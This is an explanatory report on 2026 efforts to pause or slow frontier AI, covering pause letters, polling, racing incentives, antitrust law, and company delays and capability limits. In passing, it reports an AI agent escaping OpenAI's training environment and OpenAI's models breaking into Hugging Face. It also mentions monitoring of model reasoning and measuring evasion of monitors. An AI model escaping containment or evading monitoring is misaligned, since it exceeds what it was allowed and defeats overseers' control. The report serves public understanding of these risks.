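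Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators and didn't need to wait for new laws before working on safety. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Hassabis said the direction was correct but parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but warned against leaving control of AI to "a handful of entities". President Trump objected.

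Two critics were more suspicious. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially if led by the company that was winning. Anthropic's recent decision not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing gave his objection some support, because it showed that a company that chooses its own evaluators can also turn some away.

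Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic announced a short delay to its next model the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development.

### Weaker or more workable?

| Call | Request | Who was to act | When it would end | Supporters | Result by December 2026 |
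|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, or governments if labs did not | After at least six months | Over 30,000 people, including Bengio and Musk | No pause |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Not specified | Not applicable | Leading scientists and the heads of three top AI companies | No specific action requested |
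| PauseAI, from 2023 | Halt training of the most powerful general AI | Governments, by treaty | Once AI is safe and under democratic control | Volunteers and protesters | No halt |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Not specified | Once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 71,390 signatures | No prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research | A coalition led by the US and China | Once AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades | MIRI | No treaty |
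| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools for pacing automated AI research | The US government, with other countries | Not specified | Over 1,300 employees of AI companies | Policy proposals, and Amodei's plan |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, limits on the rate of progress, international agreements | AI companies, then governments | Not specified | Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Anthropic and OpenAI committed to evaluators |

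The requests became milder after 2025, mostly because different people were making them. Campaigners outside the companies first asked for a six-month pause and later for a halt that might last decades. People inside the companies first signed a warning that made no request, then asked for the ability to slow down. A few company researchers had signed the earlier calls, and the three chief executives had signed the 2023 warning. The change in 2026 was that senior people at several rival companies publicly asked for something that might one day restrict their own work.

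They asked for something clearly weaker than a pause. The US government could help develop every tool the employees wanted and never use any of them. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and he gave no figure for how fast AI should improve. Without such a limit, nobody can show that a company has exceeded it. The 2023 letter was also imprecise, but once Google announced that it was training Gemini, outsiders could tell that it had not complied.

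The 2026 requests are more workable in one important way, because they start with the problem of verification. The 2023 signatories wanted a verifiable pause but had no way to verify one, and no company had much reason to trust that its rivals had stopped. The 2023 letter had already called for independent audits and for tracking large pools of computing power. The employees and executives behind the 2026 requests took up many of the measures the letter's signatories had wanted, but left out the immediate halt.

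MIRI's treaty would need similar verification systems, and its staged version also begins with building trust and transparency. People who want a ban and people who want only the option of slowing down could therefore support the same first steps. They disagree about how much time is left. If Scher and colleagues are right that every year of delay makes AI harder to monitor, the limits that verification tools are designed to check might no longer work after the several years spent building those tools.

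So far, companies have mainly accepted the least burdensome proposal. Under Amodei's first step, evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could report that a company was breaking its safety commitments, but they would not have the power to make it slow down.

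## Does the public want a pause, and does it vote on the question?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a majority back a pause when pollsters offer no better alternative. Support falls to about a fifth when people can choose mandatory safety standards instead, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. In the November 2026 midterm elections, many people did vote against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, but they seem to have been more concerned about their electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

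### Too fast, slower, paused or banned

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, and YouGov found 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later. The pollsters used different wording, so these figures can't show whether the share rose or fell over the year.

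The parties may have moved apart, however. In YouGov's second poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought so. President Trump had come out against a slowdown in between, which may have influenced some Republicans.

People can say AI is moving "too fast" without wanting any particular policy, and their answers to poll questions about slowing down depend on how much the question seems to demand. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That wording is hard to disagree with because it pairs going slowly with getting it right and mentions no drawback. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown, found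 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Most of the detailed polling on pauses and bans comes from groups that campaign on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each approach separately, so at least a third must have supported both, even though a pause would stop development altogether. Regulating AI like ordinary software was at least as popular as pausing it.

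*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. Campaigners would call that a pause. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards rather than no regulation.

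Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. This condition is close to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 proposal to prohibit superintelligence. The question offered no alternative, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, so support for such a ban is probably lower than 82%.

The 21% may understate support for a ban, because the AI Policy Institute described the standards as including guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. Voters were therefore choosing between a ban and rules that would apparently make a ban unnecessary. Nobody yet knows how to write such rules for superintelligence, and voters who doubted the standards would work would have more reason to choose the ban.

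| Position | Share who held it | Source | Commissioned or run by a campaign group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | Fortune | No |
| Companies should create AI slowly and get it right first time | 77% | AURN News | No |
| Development should be slow and heavily regulated | Nearly three-quarters | Bryson Gillette | Yes |
| Developers should pause now until they prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds | Bryson Gillette | Yes |
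| Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% | Bryson Gillette | Yes |
| A temporary ban is better than no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute | Yes |
| A temporary ban is better than mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute | Yes |

Support for regulation is much less sensitive to wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a Rutgers University poll, found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

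But many people who want rules don't trust the government to make good ones. Two-thirds of respondents in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) thought federal policy would probably or certainly fail to do so. Voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were split over whether Congress should take control of AI development or the industry should monitor itself. These doubts are a particular problem for a pause, since a government would probably have to enforce it and decide when to end it.

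### China, jobs and cures

People seem to find medical benefits a more persuasive reason to build advanced AI than competition with China. Bryson Gillette asked people to rate reasons for developing AI that could match human experts. 83% said curing diseases was a good reason, and 60% said competing with other countries was. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half said it was very or extremely important for the government to focus on competing with China. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control, and about as many said it of protecting workers. Republicans gave more weight to competing with China than Democrats did.

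Only 58% of respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Almost as many (65%) said the same about concentration of power, so extinction hardly stood out from the other risks.

These questions show how much people value each goal but not how many would give up a pause to achieve it. A pollster could find out by asking two random groups the same question about a pause and telling only one group that China might pull ahead. YouGov's 2023 experiment on the pause letter tested a different objection and was too small to detect a modest effect.

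Worry about jobs seems to raise support for restrictions most where people can already see the threat. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, Jain found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

### Many worried people, few votes

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, is the clearest measure of the gap between how many voters fear AI and how many prioritise it. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and prioritised AI, so roughly two-thirds of those who prioritised AI must have had other concerns in mind. Rounding makes that fraction imprecise,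 but a politician appealing to voters who prioritise AI would mostly be addressing people with worries other than extinction.

Jain argues that people who expect AI to end humanity still vote on other issues because the danger stays theoretical until they see AI affecting their own lives. Some may also have called this outcome "likely" without much conviction, as people often do in polls about disasters. Others may believe what they said but see no candidate who would do anything about it.

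If candidates do not differ on AI, a voter who cares about the issue cannot use it to choose between them. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought one party would handle AI better than the other. The AI Policy Institute celebrated that Democrats and Republicans were within two to six points of each other on its main safety questions. Such agreement could help a bill pass, but it also makes it harder for either party to win votes by supporting one.

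Suppose one candidate backs a slowdown and the opponent does not. Among 1,000 voters, about 60 would put AI in their top two issues. If 40 of them wanted a slowdown and 20 didn't, and half of each group already planned to vote for the candidate they agreed with, the candidate backing a slowdown would win over 20 voters and lose 10. That candidate would gain 10 votes overall and the opponent would lose 10, a change in the margin of 20 votes, or 2 percentage points. This could decide a close race, but politicians in safe seats could ignore it. Two points is a high estimate, because it assumes that everyone who prioritises AI would choose a candidate based on it.

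An issue can suddenly start to matter to voters. Jain compared AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationwide, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that AI would matter to voters only after a crisis. Others had long hoped that such a crisis would serve as a warning shot. But voters knew which party had wanted *Roe* overturned, and neither party was obviously to blame when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July.

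### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres had helped shape important races. It is much less clear how many votes that opposition moved. The pollster Alex Lundry collected the main poll results soon afterwards in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23% who called them crucial. In the Associated Press's poll of some 80,000 voters (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), about a quarter called AI data centres crucial.

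In other surveys, few people ranked the issue first. In an NBC poll in October, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters, and 3% said data centres were the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would presumably welcome that result, but NBC had no such interest and got the same figure.

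TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains much of the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of that whole half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. NBC's 56% therefore probably includes many people who would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned data centres. In the same exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said so of the cost of living.

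CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. But 62% of Republicans also opposed having one in their community, and most Republicans still voted for their own party. Some may have had a Republican candidate who shared their view. For the rest, the issue evidently mattered less than party.

Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running ads that called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also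 won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

These victories are weak evidence that the issue decided any races, because Democrats did well across the country and Trump was unpopular for many reasons. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledged that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats had little to attack them for. Democrats may also have run more of these ads in places where they were already struggling. No post-election study has separated these explanations.

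Democrats may be starting to gain an advantage on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that they had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The poll was released by Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in telling Democrats that the issue helps them. Even if the figure is right, the advantage may not extend to AI risk.

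### Power bills or fear of AI?

Voters were far more decisive when they voted on data centres directly. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted 41 measures, two of which that side lost. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for a project that had reportedly already collapsed.

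New Jersey voters are more opposed to data centres the closer they are to home. In a Stockton University poll, 40% opposed data centres nationally and 40% favoured them, but opposition rose to 52% for data centres in New Jersey and 65% for one in the respondent's own town. This suggests that people aren't voting mainly out of fear of AI, since a model trained three states away is just as dangerous as one trained nearby.

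The reasons people give also suggest that local effects matter most. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% named harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. "Harms from AI" could include job losses and misinformation, so the share thinking about loss of control may be below 15%. Lundry thought voters were using data centres to protest about the cost of living, because they can't vote down the price of groceries. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) likewise attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The Annenberg surveys fit this explanation, since opposition to local data centres rose while expectations about AI barely changed.

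The AI Policy Institute found the best evidence on the other side. When the choice was between no local data centre and one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose no data centre. Only 38% did when the data centre's AI would have to meet rules on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protection. Opposition fell by a third even though none of those rules would lower anyone's electricity bill. Some people were perhaps just reassured that there would be rules of any kind, but others probably do object to the data centre's AI.

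A town that blocks a data centre makes computing power scarcer, whether it does so to keep power bills down or because it fears extinction. But developers could win over many of the voters worried about bills without slowing AI, by paying for their own power plants and protecting local customers from higher prices.

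## Why have AI companies not slowed down on their own?

The heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower progress, and each company could postpone its next model at any time, without a law or an election. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in the autumn of 2026, but neither stopped trying to build more capable AI. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed "intense competitive pressure". Whether that pressure makes racing sensible depends on how much a company would lose in a disaster.

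### When racing pays

In an invented example, two AI companies can each race or slow down. Being ahead is worth 10 to a company, being level 5, and being behind 0. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is 20% if both race, 15% if one does, and 5% if neither does. A company's expected value is the value of its position minus the chance of disaster times the harm it would suffer. If that harm is 20, a company that races alone can expect 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 7.

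| This company | Its rival | Payoff if disaster costs 20 | If it costs 75 | If it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 4 | 1.25 | −5 |
| Races | Slows | 7 | −1.25 | −20 |
| Slows | Races | −3 | −11.25 | −30 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −10 | −35 |

When the loss from a disaster is 20, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 rather than 4 if the rival slows down, and 1 rather than −3 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a mutual promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

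When a disaster counts as a loss of 200, a company does better by slowing down, whether its rival also slows down (−5 against −20) or races (−30 against −35). A rival that races still puts the careful company in danger, but joining the race would increase that danger.

In this example, if the cost is anywhere between 50 and 100, such as 75, each company should do whatever it expects the other to do. Both would then keep a promise to slow down, even with no one to punish cheating, as long as each was confident that the other was keeping it too.

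Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used similar games to argue that a race is not always a prisoner's dilemma. She thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, partly because they assumed they were in an arms race. In her arms race, a side loses 1 by building and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone, so each side does better by building whatever the other does. She then added a 50% chance that both sides lose everything if either builds. With that risk, each side does best by copying the other. If the other side does nothing, building has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If the other side builds, building gives −6 and doing nothing gives −10.

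With Grace's numbers, the ordinary arms race returns when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and building is never worthwhile when that chance is above 90%. Few people who run AI companies think disaster is nearly that likely. But the thresholds are this high because the example treats destruction as only ten times as bad as the cost of building, and Grace points out that human extinction would be much worse than that. With a more realistic figure, a much smaller chance of disaster would make racing a mistake.

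She also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one case, AI built without any safety work had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent put everything into speed. A player who put everything into safety would cut their own chance of winning from 50% to zero. This was still the player's best choice, because giving the opponent the benefit of half that safety work outweighed an even chance of winning with unsafe AI. Changing the numbers can reverse this result, which supports her modest conclusion that people can't assume racing is in their interest.

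### What the example leaves out

A company may count only its own losses. If its leaders and investors treat a disaster as a loss of 20 while everyone else would lose 200, the company will race even though the public would be much better off if it slowed down. Better information about the danger would not change that choice unless the company also cared about the losses to others or a court made it pay for them.

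The example also leaves out AI companies' common belief that the danger depends on who is ahead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put Anthropic's position in numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The arithmetic is right, but every company can believe it is the most careful one, and they cannot all be correct.

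Amodei gives a different reason for staying ahead, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even its best practices are inadequate. Amodei's examples support his claim that companies copy each other's safety practices, but they don't show that the copying reduces risk more than the faster race increases it.

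The example also assumes that only the two companies can win. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the eventual winner could be the AI itself.

Real companies also can't see clearly what their rivals are doing. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is sensible for a company in a race, but it makes it harder for rivals to know whether Anthropic has slowed down. They would need to know that before they could safely slow down too.

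### Money

Companies have already committed large sums to AI on the assumption that it will keep improving. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank of England warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

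Companies that have borrowed owe interest whether or not their models improve, and chips lose value as better ones come out. If $650 billion of equipment lasted five years, leaving it idle for six weeks would waste about $15 billion. A company that stopped training new models could still use its chips to run existing ones for customers, so its loss would be smaller. But it would lose more if customers left for a rival with a better model, or if investors decided its growth was over.

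Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading in November. Its new shareholders can't do much to stop it from slowing down. According to Fortune's October report on the filing, most of the board is elected by a trust whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to attract staff with shares. Even so, its managers are unusually free to put safety first.

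OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. Postponing a listing spares a company daily pressure from the stock market, but the company still has to satisfy its private investors.

Grace thinks people overestimate how hard such economic forces are to resist. Her examples of valuable technologies that people have held back include nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that economic incentives can be overcome, but in most of them the restraint came from governments or strong public disapproval, not from competing companies. The closest case on her list to voluntary restraint is the moratorium that early genetic engineers organised on some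 of their own experiments, but they did not have hundreds of billions of dollars invested in continuing.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competitors could escape a prisoner's dilemma by making a binding agreement, but agreeing to hold back their products may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products can hurt customers much as an agreement to raise prices does. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to hold back pollution controls. The defendants settled that year.

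Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, so their society should be allowed to ban competitive bidding. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies that agreed to limit how fast their models improved would be making a similar argument, though they might have better evidence of danger.

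Under antitrust law, each AI company can still decide on its own to slow down, and companies can lobby together for a law that limits them all. They can often agree on safety standards too, provided the standards don't restrict competition more than necessary. A company worried about the legality of a joint limit could ask Congress for an exemption. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. He was probably right about outside evaluators and testing, but a shared speed limit would carry much more legal risk. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to that limit, which would slow AI most, but it isn't a good reason to avoid smaller steps.

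### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it did so "at a real competitive cost". This is an example of a leading company stopping some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals, although it took an incident to prompt the pause.

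Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused model launches. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

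The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures below are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Median estimate of the delay it causes |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
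| Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A waiting period gains more because it would repeatedly keep the newest model from helping to build the next one. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers observe them for as long as rapid progress lasts, and the estimate for 60 to 90 days generously applies the rule to every small improvement.

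These figures are very uncertain. The group thinks its estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. It also wants a pause as soon as possible, so it has little reason to favor a company that rejects one. Even if the true effect were five times larger than estimated, six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous AI by about two weeks.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. A company can lose much of its commercial advantage while hardly slowing AI at all, which gives companies a strong reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

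Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining new models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released four days later, gives this some support. The charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had a powerful new model to work on while it postponed the next.

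The delay could still be sincere. Another commenter argued that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. A third thought it would be foolish to lose so much trust for such a small gain. The company may have chosen a time when a delay meant giving up relatively little.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

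### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also praised commercial competition for driving progress and helping prevent concentration of power. They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

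OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens. For a passage of *N* tokens, if *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Researchers call the logarithm of perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, before a company trains the model further to solve problems and behave well.

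Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published OpenAI's scores, even though this helped competitors. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to stopping at a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that models write down.

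A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power, because perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. A compute limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have affected those models, however capable they were.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve and three objections. He pointed out that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and error. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. He also argued that companies could shift their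 scores by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

OpenAI's older models show that the omission is serious. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 had a higher (worse) loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A ban on losses below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have allowed the whole rise in METR's time horizon from GPT-4 to o3. Mowshowitz (2026) also noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score had changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

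Comparing companies' models is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. An unadjusted limit would therefore stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees quickly replied that researchers can correct for this, but Kaplan said each company also measured loss with its own code, so for now only the slopes of their curves were comparable.

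Kaplan's objections to using loss alone are convincing, but Pachocki had also called for "other measurements". Kaplan offered to share data with OpenAI and wanted to add measures of overall capability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post objected to any limit on finished models, because companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which would slow those discoveries too.

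Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly described its immediate effect, but by publishing their loss curves, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up some of the secrecy that makes it hard for rivals to trust one another.

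### Do such calls protect the companies making them?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies warn about danger to keep out competitors. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha describes this as a familiar response to Amodei's essays and rejects it, believing that Amodei feels obliged to say what he thinks is coming. But a rule can protect large companies from competition even if the people who proposed it were sincere.

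Compulsory testing and auditing could easily have that effect. A hypothetical $20 million test would be a minor expense for Anthropic but might ruin a start-up. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as Amodei's proposals for frontier AI do. Any start-up that reached the frontier would still face the cost.

A limit on the speed of AI development would protect the leading companies more than a fixed limit on capability, because everyone would slow down and keep their place. Under a fixed limit, a company six months behind would catch up six months after the leaders reached the limit, and the leaders would then have no better model to sell. The leaders would benefit most from a rule that restricted only their competitors, so it matters whether they accept the limits they propose for others. Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60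 to 90 days Amodei recommends requiring by law.

Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as self-protection. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they complied with AI legislation. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would have asked for the opposite on both points.

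## Why has the US government not imposed a pause?

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, the day after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one. His opposition made a federal pause nearly impossible for now, but it can't be the whole explanation. President Biden, who took AI risk more seriously, didn't impose a pause either, and in 2024 a Democratic governor vetoed the strongest AI safety bill that any state legislature had passed.

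### The refusal

When a reporter asked Trump on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI but didn't name any, and he blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". He had dismissed fears of extinction three days earlier, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

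David Sacks, an investor who had shaped much of Trump's AI policy, gave a more careful answer. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes him telling companies that he supported them slowing down if their unreleased models scared them enough, "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Amodei had just asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and Sacks's answer ruled one out.

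Sacks had a point that a company can hold back its own model without permission, but companies probably do need permission to jointly limit the pace of progress because of antitrust law.

### The administration's reasons

Trump's main reason for not imposing a pause was the fear of losing to China, and he argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that losing the lead would be "a national security threat". People who want a slowdown reply that being first doesn't help a country that can't control what it has built. Trump's argument also depends on how close China is to the US in AI, which is disputed.

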